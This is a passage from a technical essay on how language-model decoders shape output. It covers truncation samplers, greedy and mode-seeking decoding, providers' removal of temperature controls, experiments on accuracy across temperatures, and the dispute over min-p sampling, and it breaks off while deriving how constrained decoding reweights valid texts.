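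The output-layer theory also fails part of the test. Izzo fitted a table of log-probabilities directly to the counts, constrained only by a rank limit of 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. This table matched the counts much more closely than even the largest trained model, which has 12 billion parameters. A layer that narrow could therefore represent the real frequencies, but the models did not learn to. The sample is small next to the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more contexts.

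One possible explanation is that the narrow layer obstructs learning. In training, the corrections for all 50,000 logits have to pass back through it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes how this compresses the corrections and loses information. It adds that the rank limit itself partly restricts models in practice.

### Rare words that people do choose

Both explanations concern tokens that should have no probability, but truncation removes every token below its cutoff. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models, from GPT-2 XL to the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2, over 5,261 human-written passages of fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. They measured how often each truncation rule would have removed the token the writer chose. The table compares the share of human-chosen tokens that each rule removes with the share of the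 model's probability that it removes.

| Rule | Model's probability removed | Human tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Locally typical, mass 0.2 | 54% | 54.9% |

At top-p 0.9, a 200-token human passage contains about 18 tokens on average that the decoder could not have produced. A separate analysis with GPT-2 found that content words were overrepresented among the excluded tokens. Locally typical sampling with a mass of 0.2, the setting that raters scored highest for stories, excludes more than half of the tokens people choose. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that human writers stay close to the expected information. In every model, epsilon- and eta-sampling each had a setting that removed 23 to 38 percent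 fewer human tokens than top-p 0.9 while keeping fewer candidates on average, which supports Hewitt and colleagues' criticism of top-p.

The two columns are nearly equal, which contradicts the claim that models give the tail too much total probability. If models gave the tail twice its real probability, people would choose tokens from it only half as often as the models predict. However, a model can give the tail the right total probability but put it on the wrong tokens. Suppose writers use one of twenty technical terms 5 percent of the time at some step, and the model spreads its 5 percent evenly over those twenty terms and 10,000 unsuitable words. The totals would match, but almost every token the model drew from its tail would be wrong. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match does not show that the probabilities are accurate. An average over many contexts can also hide errors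 that cancel out. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) tested whether the set that top-p keeps contains the correct word with probability $p$. For the OPT models it did not, and larger models were moderately worse.

A token's rank and probability are therefore poor guides to whether it is correct. A cutoff removes correct but unlikely technical terms along with nonsense, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that methods like theirs risk making models unable to talk about names and topics that are already rare. A cutoff also keeps wrong tokens that the model considers likely, such as a plausible but incorrect number in a calculation. This may be one reason truncation does not always improve accuracy, though La Rosa found gains for some models at high temperatures.

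*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) tries to set the cutoff by correctness instead. It estimates how often a token with a given rank and probability is right, and removes tokens whose estimate is too low. If even the most probable token falls below the cutoff, its threshold methods always choose that token. Eta-sampling, by contrast, admits more tokens in uncertain contexts. The difference partly reflects the task. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* is about reasoning problems, where a flat distribution often means that the model cannot reliably produce the right answer. In a story, a flat distribution may mean that many words would fit.

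## The views that favour the single likeliest answer, or the model together with its decoder

With or without truncation, sampling can return a different text on every run. Many users want one answer to one question, and for them the natural candidate is the text to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid c)$$

Statisticians call the single likeliest answer the mode of the distribution. Greedy decoding is the usual substitute for finding the mode, but it can produce a different answer, as in the "Hermione Granger" example.

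### Reasons to prefer the likeliest answer

The best argument for always giving the likeliest answer is accuracy. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that these probabilities match how often each answer is right. Always giving the first answer is right 60 percent of the time. Sampling is right only when the sampled answer happens to be the correct one, which is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52 percent, of the time. The sum of the squared probabilities cannot exceed the highest probability, so for a calibrated model that gets one attempt, giving the likeliest answer is on average at least as accurate as sampling.

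Always giving the likeliest answer also removes random variation between test runs. If a model has a 0.6 chance of sampling the right answer to each of 200 test questions, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Two runs of the same model can easily differ by five points, and a developer could mistake the difference for an improvement.

The third reason is reproducibility, since in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Commercial services have never fully achieved this. In 2024 Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* recommended low temperatures for prompts that need a less open-ended answer, but described responses at a temperature of 0 as "mostly deterministic".

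### What exact search found in machine translation

Machine translation is a good test of this view because a translation system has a single task and its output is short enough to search thoroughly. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by at most one, so a partial translation never becomes more probable as it grows. The search can therefore abandon any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

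Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence in a standard English–German test set. Their model was a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies today's language models. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search, the usual method, rarely returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable one in most cases, even when it kept a hundred partial translations at once. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the system depended on its search making the right number of errors.

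Suppose a translator has to make twenty independent choices of wording, each between an option with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4. The most probable full translation then has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about one in 27,000. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of one in 10,000, the empty translation is the mode, even though the same model, sampled without modification, would write a full translation 9,999 times out of 10,000. With 18 choices or fewer, the best full translation would still be more probable than the empty one. Each further choice multiplies the best full translation's probability by 0.6, while the probability of stopping immediately stays the same.

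Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model because they thought it failed to account for whether a translation conveys all of its source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed the problem to the search for the mode, the single most likely translation. They found that translations sampled from such models reproduced several statistics of the training data well, whereas those produced by beam search departed from them. Even the most likely translations together held so little of the probability that Eikema and Aziz considered the mode essentially arbitrary.

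They recommended choosing a single translation with the whole distribution in view. The method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws $N$ translations $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the model and returns the candidate that is on average most similar to them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_h \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u(h, y_i)$$

The candidates $h$ can be the samples, and $u$ measures how similar two translations are. An empty translation scores poorly because it resembles none of the others. An approximate version was competitive with beam search in the reported experiments. A user can therefore get a single answer without searching for the most likely output.

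Both studies examined translation models from 2019 and 2020, and neither shows that an empty reply is a current chat model's most likely output. But the other half of the argument applies to any model when many wordings are acceptable, because any one long text must then have a tiny probability.

### Short answers suffer less

A defender of the likeliest answer can reply that most questions with a right answer have a short one. When asked to name the capital of Australia in one word, a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Canberra", so the mode summarises the distribution very well. The same is true of long texts that a model has memorised, such as the Harry Potter novel that Llama 3.1 70B reproduced under greedy decoding.

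The reply works only if the text contains nothing but the short answer. Suppose a model can phrase its answer freely. It gives the right answer a total probability of 0.7, spread evenly over ten wordings, and gives one wrong sentence 0.1. Each right wording has a probability of 0.07, so the wrong sentence is the most likely text even though the right answer is seven times as likely. A user usually wants the most likely answer rather than the most likely text.

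Models that reason in writing before they answer widen this gap. The probability of a final answer $a$ is a sum over every reasoning text $r$ that could precede it:

$$p(a \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\, p(a \mid c, r)$$

Greedy decoding follows one $r$, which may contribute a negligible share of the sum. Sampling many complete responses and counting their final answers estimates $p(a \mid c)$ directly.

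Karan and Du's sampler gained accuracy by favouring probable texts, although the greedy answers on TruthfulQA showed that the most frequent answer is not always the better one. These results make high probability a useful guide to which text to return, but they give no reason to regard that text as the model's only real answer. A model that favours one of two answers 51 to 49 returns the same likeliest answer as a model that favours it 99 to 1, and a user who receives only that answer cannot tell the two models apart.

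### No decoder, no text

According to the remaining view, none of these settings is privileged. A model produces no text without a decoder, so people always encounter and judge the "generation distribution" of the model and decoder together.

A mathematical argument supports treating the model and its decoder as one system, since a temperature of 1 is only a convention about the scale of the logits. Suppose one company serves a model at a temperature of 0.5. A second company takes the same model, doubles every logit by doubling the parameters of the last layer, and serves it at a temperature of 1. The two services produce every text with exactly the same probability. Yet their distributions at temperature 1 differ, and the first company's is a flatter one that its customers never receive. Users could not tell from the outputs which arrangement a service uses.

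The argument for treating a model and its decoder as one system is much stronger for chat products than for base models. The training loss fixes the scale of a base model's logits, but the scale in a post-trained model depends on the sampling temperature used in reinforcement learning, which companies seldom publish.

Truncation cannot be absorbed into the weights in this way, because a softmax with finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But an outsider who sees only texts cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of one in a billion.

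### What providers now allow

Until recently, paying API customers could vary the decoder and compare the results. The three largest American providers no longer allow this on most of their newest models.

Anthropic tells developers in its migration guide that, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, and that the same is true of Sonnet 5. It advises omitting these settings and guiding the model through the prompt.

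OpenAI fixed the temperature for some GPT-5 models. In the developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who asked gpt-5-nano for a temperature of 0.1 quotes the error message "Only the default (1) value is supported". According to the same thread, gpt-5-chat-latest still accepted both temperature and top-p. Newer models have similar restrictions. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 September 2026 says that GPT-6 Astra supports neither custom temperature or top-p values nor log probabilities, which show how probable the model considered each token. For the rest of that family, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these parameters unless they switch reasoning off. Reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the parameters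 without exception.

Google moved more gradually, as the defaults Google Cloud lists for its Flash models show. The December 2025 values come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash*, and the later ones from its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

| Model | Released | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 0 to 2, default 1.0 | 0 to 1, default 0.95 | 64, fixed |
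| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 1.0, fixed | 0.95, fixed | 64, fixed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 1.0, fixed | 0.95, fixed | 64, fixed |

When Gemini 3 appeared, Google only advised against changing the temperature. Users then noticed the temperature and top-p controls disappearing for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one user objected that long chats need lower values, and another pointed out that the programming interface still accepted them. Google later announced that the interface ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models, and that future generations will return an error if they are set.

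The companies leave users some control over the decoder. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* suggests controlling determinism with the thinking level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers, and with output schemas, which prescribe a format. A schema constrains the decoder, whereas the thinking level and the prompt change the context, and so the distribution that the decoder receives. A prompt can therefore move an answer from third place to first, which no temperature can do. But the size of its effect follows no formula, so nobody can work out from the prompted results what the model would have done without the prompt.

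### What outsiders can still measure

The model-with-decoder view describes these products well, because the decoder has become part of the product and anyone testing it from outside measures the model and decoder together.

The name of a setting can therefore be misleading. If Google Cloud's service applies the defaults it lists, Gemini 3.6 Flash at "temperature 1.0" samples from a truncated distribution, in which tokens ranked 65th or lower can never appear and top-p at 0.95 removes others. Silently ignoring a parameter is also riskier for research than refusing it. An old test script that requests a temperature of 0 fails at once on Claude Opus 5 but still runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, where its author may report results sampled at 1.0 as greedy.

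The loss of log probabilities matters as much as the loss of temperature. Customers could once get a response's probability from a single call, but now they must repeat the call and count how often the response appears. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100,000 calls. Anthropic and Google also no longer accept prefilled answers, in which the customer writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. Prefilling directly showed how a model would continue from an opening it would rarely produce itself.

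For short answers, an outsider can recover some of the control by asking the same question twice, keeping the answer if both responses agree and starting again otherwise. An answer with probability $p$ then passes with probability $p^2$, which has exactly the effect of applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers. For the five drinks, this procedure would return "tea" 77 percent of the time, as in the temperature table, and would need about six calls per accepted answer. Requiring three matching responses gives a temperature of one third. The method fails for long texts, since two of them almost never match, and it can only lower the temperature. To simulate a higher one, an outsider would have to estimate the frequency of every answer and reweight them, and answers removed by truncation would still be missing.

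Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights using any decoder, but few newer commercial models accept a temperature setting, even with reasoning off. Experiments that vary temperature therefore depend increasingly on downloadable models, older commercial ones, and those few newer ones. It is uncertain how far their results apply to the leading products in normal use.

### What two decoders on one model share

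One objection is that two decoders running on the same model have a lot in common, and that this common part deserves a name. Given the same context, both start from the same logits. Someone who knows those logits can calculate what any decoder would do with them, including untried ones. Knowing one decoder's outputs is much less useful. For example, a complete record of greedy outputs doesn't show how close the second choice was at any step.

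Developers can also change the model and its decoder separately. Further training alters the output under every decoder, while a new truncation rule leaves the logits unchanged. So if top-k keeps a dangerous instruction out of a company's product, the model can still produce it without top-k, and anyone who obtains the weights can turn it off.

Defenders of the model-with-decoder view can accept that two decoders use the same model and still deny that they share a distribution over texts. The decoders share a function from contexts to logits, though they may rarely apply it to the same contexts, because one early token can lead to different continuations. The function yields a distribution over texts only once the logits have a chosen scale. The training loss sets that scale for a base model, but the developer sets it for a closed, post-trained model, and outsiders cannot independently check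 whether the distribution they receive is the one that training produced.

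## Is the tail noise or information? Tests of accuracy and text quality

Cutting the tail should make answers more accurate and prose better if the tail is mostly noise, but it should help little and reduce variety somewhat if the tail mostly holds rare but real language. Researchers have tested this mainly on questions with one checkable answer and less often on stories. The results depend on the temperature at which samplers are compared, because a temperature above 1 gives the tail more probability before any sampler cuts it.

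### Thirteen models at three temperatures

Most published gains from truncation come from temperatures between 1.5 and 3, while the defaults that La Rosa collected mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0. To test sampling near those defaults, La Rosa ran thirteen downloadable post-trained models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Ten of the models ran under eight decoding configurations: greedy decoding, plain temperature sampling, top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05, top-nσ at 1, and top-p and min-p again with truncation before temperature. La Rosa repeated every sampled configuration three times and kept the prompts, length limits and software the same, since software alone can shift scores.

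When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain temperature sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows the six, followed by the two others with the largest losses.

| Model | Correct at 0.7 | Correct at 1.0 | Correct at 1.3 | Points lost, 0.7 to 1.3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 38 (28 to 48) |
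| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 33% | 3% | 37 (27 to 47) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% | 29 (18 to 40) |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 19 (10 to 29) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 17 (10 to 25) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 43% | 27% | 17 (9 to 25) |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 35% | 20% | 9 (1 to 18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 66% | 58% | 7 (−1 to 16) |

La Rosa calls the first six models fragile and the other seven robust, although the intervals of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B overlap. On GSM8K, where a typical answer is about half as long, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B had large losses (30 and 38 points). This fits the prediction that errors accumulate, since longer answers give a model more chances to go wrong.

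The software did not cause the collapse. Llama-3.2-3B lost about as much when La Rosa ran it through a second engine with its official 16-bit weights. Post-training does matter. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes lost half as many points, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose by 38 points, against 75 for Llama. La Rosa did not test the base model, so it is unclear whether Llama's post-training made the model more fragile or Hermes's made it less so.

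### Runaway answers

A model can lose a point by finishing with a wrong answer or by never giving a readable one. La Rosa capped each output at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and counted the two failures separately. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, the share of MMLU-Pro outputs that hit the limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in all six fragile models, while the share that finished with a wrong answer fell or stayed flat. One output from Llama-3.1-8B begins by explaining how to value an inventory and ends in a string of unrelated words, including "sediment", "France" and "coaching".

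An output can also hit the limit because the model is wordy. La Rosa therefore had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 outputs from four of the models without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. All eight of the Llama-3.1-8B outputs that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 had degenerated, while all eight that hit it at 0.7 were coherent reasoning that was cut off. The audit did not cover Hermes-3, Qwen3.5 or OLMo-3, so the evidence of degeneration in those models is indirect.

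Some models also gave worse answers when they did finish. On MMLU-Pro at temperature 1.3, the completed answers from Hermes-3-8B scored 16 points below greedy decoding, and those from Mistral-7B scored 21 points below. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 19 of its 150 answers in the required form, but 79 percent of those were right, the same share as greedy decoding got right on the same questions. High temperature therefore turns some right answers into wrong ones, though runaway text explains most of the loss in the fragile models.

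### Where truncation helps

The next table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly by Llama-3.1-8B, the most fragile model, and Qwen2.5-7B, which kept most of its accuracy. Each figure is an average over four versions of the model that store the weights at different precisions. All runs apply temperature before truncation.

| Decoder | Llama at 0.7 | Llama at 1.0 | Llama at 1.3 | Qwen at 0.7 | Qwen at 1.0 | Qwen at 1.3 |
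|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 62.7 |
| Top-k, 40 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 57.0 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 59.7 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 61.0 |

At temperature 1.3, truncation recovered much of what Llama had lost, and top-nσ recovered nearly all of it. Every truncation sampler also improved on plain sampling at 1.3 for Hermes-3, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3. In La Rosa's 96 comparisons at 0.7 and 1.0, which covered the six robust models that ran under all eight configurations, the largest gain from truncation was 3.3 points.

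Even robust models collapse if the temperature is high enough. La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models, and all three collapsed under plain sampling, Llama-3.1-8B first and Gemma-3-12B last. Top-p delayed the collapse in half the cases, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it throughout the tested range.

These recoveries at high temperature are weak evidence about whether a model's own tail is noise. In the earlier idealised example, a temperature of 1.3 raised the tail's share of the probability from 5 to 56 percent. Text drawn from that distribution would be incoherent even if the model's original probabilities were exactly right, so the sampler is repairing damage done by the temperature. The relevant test is at a temperature of 1, where the tail has the share the model gave it. At that temperature, only Llama-3.1-8B gained clearly, by about 11 points from min-p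 and top-nσ.

At the earlier error rate of 1 percent per step, a typical MMLU-Pro answer of about 400 tokens would have a 98 percent chance of containing at least one bad token. Yet the robust models did as well with plain sampling at temperature 1.0 as with truncated sampling, so they must either draw bad tokens from the tail much less often than that or recover from them.

### What fifty questions leave open

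With 50 questions, the score of a model that answers half correctly would vary by about 7 points from one random set to the next. Repeated runs on the same questions also gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, Hermes-3-8B's accuracy fell from 46.7 to 36.0 percent between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 in one run, but was 42.7 percent at both temperatures in another. La Rosa's statement that twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy at practical temperatures is therefore less certain than it sounds. The finding that truncation does not help robust models is also approximate, because La Rosa's upper limit for the largest gain is 9 points and each sampler ran at only one setting.

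The MMLU-Pro questions were the first 50 in the file, which is sorted by subject, so they were all about business. La Rosa repeated the test on three models with 50 questions drawn from all fourteen subjects. The losses were close to the first results, at 43 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B.

The results are harder to extend to larger models that reason at length before answering. La Rosa switched written reasoning off, except in a small check on Qwen3-8B with 25 questions per test. With reasoning on, this robust model lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, with an interval from 2 to 20. Longer reasoning may therefore make a model more sensitive to temperature.

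### Wrong tokens at a few positions

Truncation leaves in place any wrong number that the model considers likely, and Troshin and colleagues measured where such errors matter. They define the sampling risk of a partial answer $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[R(x, v)\right]$$

where $R$ is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the right final answer and 0 if it does not, and $v$ is a token drawn from the decoder's distribution $p$. Suppose the next token is "20" with probability 0.7, which leads to the right answer, or "30" with probability 0.3, which leads to a wrong one. The risk is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. At a temperature of 2 it rises to 0.40. Min-p at 0.1 would not help, because its threshold is 0.07 and "30" is far above it.

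Troshin and colleagues took 100 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved with greedy decoding and computed the risk wherever the model's first choice was a whole number. The risk was high at some of these positions, which tended to be those where the model's probabilities were more spread out. This shows that a few numbers can decide the answer, but the study did not test whether the words between them are safe to sample.

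The stronger evidence comes from tests of their classifier, which switches the decoder to greedy decoding at risky positions. They generated 25 answers per problem at a range of temperatures and plotted accuracy against variety, measured by counting distinct short sequences of tokens in the correct answers. The area under this curve is larger when both stay high. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K problems, it was 0.47 for min-p with the classifier, 0.40 for min-p alone and 0.32 for top-p. The truncation methods mostly followed the same curve, with no clear winner. A rule that switched to greedy decoding based on the distribution's entropy did worse than the classifier, as one would expect if a flat distribution can reflect either real variety or ignorance.

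These tests used only Llama-3.1-8B, the model that lost the most in La Rosa's experiment, and mostly mathematics. Each new model needs its own classifier. Troshin and colleagues also examined plausible wrong tokens, whereas La Rosa mostly found incoherent text. Completed answers from Hermes-3 and Mistral-7B got worse at temperature 1.3, which suggests that both kinds of failure happen.

### The dispute over min-p

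Many claims for truncation concern variety as well as accuracy. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, claimed that min-p improves both the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The table shows some of their accuracy results for Mistral 7B, in percent.

| Test and temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
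| GSM8K, 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| GPQA, 1.0 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| GPQA, 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| GPQA, 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Min-p does lead at high temperatures, and La Rosa's results agree. But on GSM8K every method did best at the lowest of these temperatures, where min-p had no advantage over top-p. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Min-p kept the model producing valid choices at a temperature of 3, but the scores don't show that it was doing better than guessing.

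Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence in 2025 and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better than older samplers. Their main objection to the accuracy tests is unequal tuning. A method tested at more settings will tend to have a higher best score by chance. If twenty settings were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 1 point, the best of the twenty would on average score 1.9 points higher than a single setting.

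Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and a post-trained version, with 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings for each truncation sampler. They compared the samplers by the best score each reached over the same number of randomly chosen settings. The sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompt format suited only the Llama models. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same as before, except that min-p scored higher for two Gemma 2 models.

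This comparison lets each sampler use its best temperature, which is usually low enough that truncation has little effect. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at the same temperature because users choose a temperature and keep it. Both comparisons are valid for different purposes. Min-p helps users who want a high temperature, but users who only want correct answers have no reason to choose one. The case for min-p therefore depends on whether a high temperature has benefits, such as more varied stories.

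### What human raters found

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 54 people, who rated stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The paper originally compared min-p only with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper did not mention a third of the scores in its published data, which were for plain sampling. The table shows the quality score, then the diversity score, for the more permissive settings, min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.9.

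| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2.0 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3.0 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Min-p has the highest average in every row, but mostly by a small margin. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on each measure at each temperature. Five favoured min-p at the 5 percent significance level. After correction for multiple tests, only one still did, the comparison with plain sampling on quality at a temperature of 3. In their written comments, more raters preferred plain sampling than min-p.

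The original paper reached a stronger conclusion because it pooled all the scores into one test, including those from a stricter setting with top-p at 0.1. At most steps this setting leaves only the most probable token, so the three stories in a set are nearly identical, and raters gave them about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Nguyen and colleagues later told Schaeffer and colleagues that the stricter settings were experimental.

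The study also has a weakness that no test on the ratings can fix. All the raters read the same three stories for each setting, and another three from the same sampler might have scored higher or lower. Plain sampling gives a sense of this variation, because it has no strict or permissive setting and so was used the same way in both halves of the study. At a temperature of 1, its quality score was 7.55 in one half and 7.96 in the other, a difference larger than min-p's lead over plain sampling in five of the six comparisons in the table.

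The high scores at a temperature of 3 are puzzling too. In the paper's accuracy tests, Mistral Large scored only 3 percent on GPQA with plain sampling at this temperature, which suggests unreadable text, but raters gave the stories 6.83 for quality. The software may not have applied the stated temperature to the full distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising the paper and running a second study. In the revision, they added the missing scores and withdrew an estimate of how many software projects use min-p, which came from a search with many false matches. The second study used new raters, a complete story instead of three short ones, and less restrictive top-p values, and it applied temperature before truncation. Nguyen and colleagues say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue from the same data that min-p led mainly in conditions where its own scores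 were lower, so a user looking for the best stories would choose a setting where min-p had no clear lead. They also believe that one of its scores should be 5.80 instead of the printed 7.80. The conference abstract of *Turning Up the Heat* reported "a clear preference" for min-p. The revised abstract reports only "a preference", but the conclusion still calls it clear.

### Other evidence on writing

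Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare a smaller model's stories under various sampling settings with its stories under plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 1.5 won 56.5 percent of the comparisons, the best result of any setting, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The same setting with a different random seed won 52.9 percent, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Top-p at 0.9 won only about 2 percent at a temperature of 1.5, so min-p allowed a higher temperature without an obvious loss of quality. But GPT-4 Turbo compared single stories, so the test did not measure whether a set of stories was more varied.

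Newer samplers have similar gaps in their evidence. Thoughtworks (2025), the technology company behind p-less sampling, reports competitive or best results on mathematics, logic and creative writing. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, objects that the human evaluation compared p-less at a temperature of 2 with default sampling at 1, so raters could have been responding to the temperature. Schaeffer also notes that with more tuning, top-p scored 0.264 against 0.267 for p-less on the p-less paper's main accuracy measure for one model. The essay is polemical and Schaeffer is a party to the min-p dispute, but readers can check both objections against the study. Ding and colleagues report that Min-k also did well in creative writing and human evaluation. According to La Rosa, the Min-k paper shows top-k, top-p and min-p within a point of one another on GSM8K at a temperature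 of 1.

Schaeffer also discusses *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues of how alike the outputs of language models are. With min-p, 81 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Jiang and colleagues concluded that variety has to come from training, but Schaeffer objects that min-p was never shown to increase variety. The way min-p works supports the objection, because at a given temperature it only removes options. Any extra variety must come from a higher temperature that min-p makes usable. A fair test would raise the temperature, apply the truncation, and measure quality and variety over many stories per prompt, with plain sampling at temperature 1 for comparison, which none of these human studies did in full.

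### What each view can claim

In truncation's favor, it is a reliable safeguard at temperatures above 1, and Llama-3.1-8B gained from it at 1.0 as well. La Rosa tested only post-trained models, but the theories about tail errors were developed for base models. Post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so it may already have removed much of the noise that truncation was meant to cut.

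At a temperature of 1 without truncation, robust models lost no measurable accuracy, and raters scored plain sampling almost as high as min-p (7.96 against 8.02 for quality). These results support sampling from the model's own distribution by showing that the tail did little harm. They don't show that the tail contains information, because a question with one right answer gives a rare word little chance to help.

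Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. On MMLU-Pro, it beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 by 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 9 for Hermes-3-8B, but trailed it by 3 for Gemma-3-12B. The evidence for greedy decoding is weaker in story writing, where its stories won only 46.6 percent of the comparisons GPT-4 Turbo judged against plain sampling at temperature 1.

The strong interaction between sampling settings is consistent with the view that only a model together with its decoder has a distribution. At a temperature of 1.3 and a top-p of 0.95, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16 percent on MMLU-Pro when temperature was applied first and 37.5 percent when truncation was applied first. A claim that top-p helps or does not help means little unless it specifies the model, the temperature and the order of operations.

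## What output constraints, token biases and repetition penalties do to a model's preferences

Temperature and truncation treat two tokens with the same probability alike, but other settings target particular tokens. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a required format, a logit bias raises or lowers the scores of tokens the user names, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Software that reads a model's output often needs constrained decoding, because one missing bracket can make a reply unusable.

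### How constrained decoding works

The user specifies a format, such as a list of permitted answers, the grammar of a programming language, or a JSON schema, which prescribes the fields of a structured record. A text is valid if it follows the format. At each step the decoder

1. sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text could follow it,
2. divides the remaining probabilities by their sum,
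3. draws a token from the result.

The sum in step 2 is the valid mass, $\alpha_t$, the share of the model's probability at generation step $t$ that goes to permitted tokens. A permitted token with probability $p$ therefore gets a new probability of $p/\alpha_t$. Engineers often call this procedure masking. Text generated this way cannot break the format, but it may hit a length limit before it is complete.

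### Why masking changes the choice between valid texts

A format rules some texts out but gives no reason to change the relative probabilities of the rest. If the model gives one valid text twice the probability of another, a faithful decoder would write it twice as often. The model's distribution restricted to valid texts has this property, since it divides every valid text's probability by the same number:

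$$p(y \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \text{ valid}} p(y')$$

Masking divides by the valid mass at every step, so its probability for the same text is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\alpha_1 \times \alpha_2 \times \dots \times \alpha_n}$$

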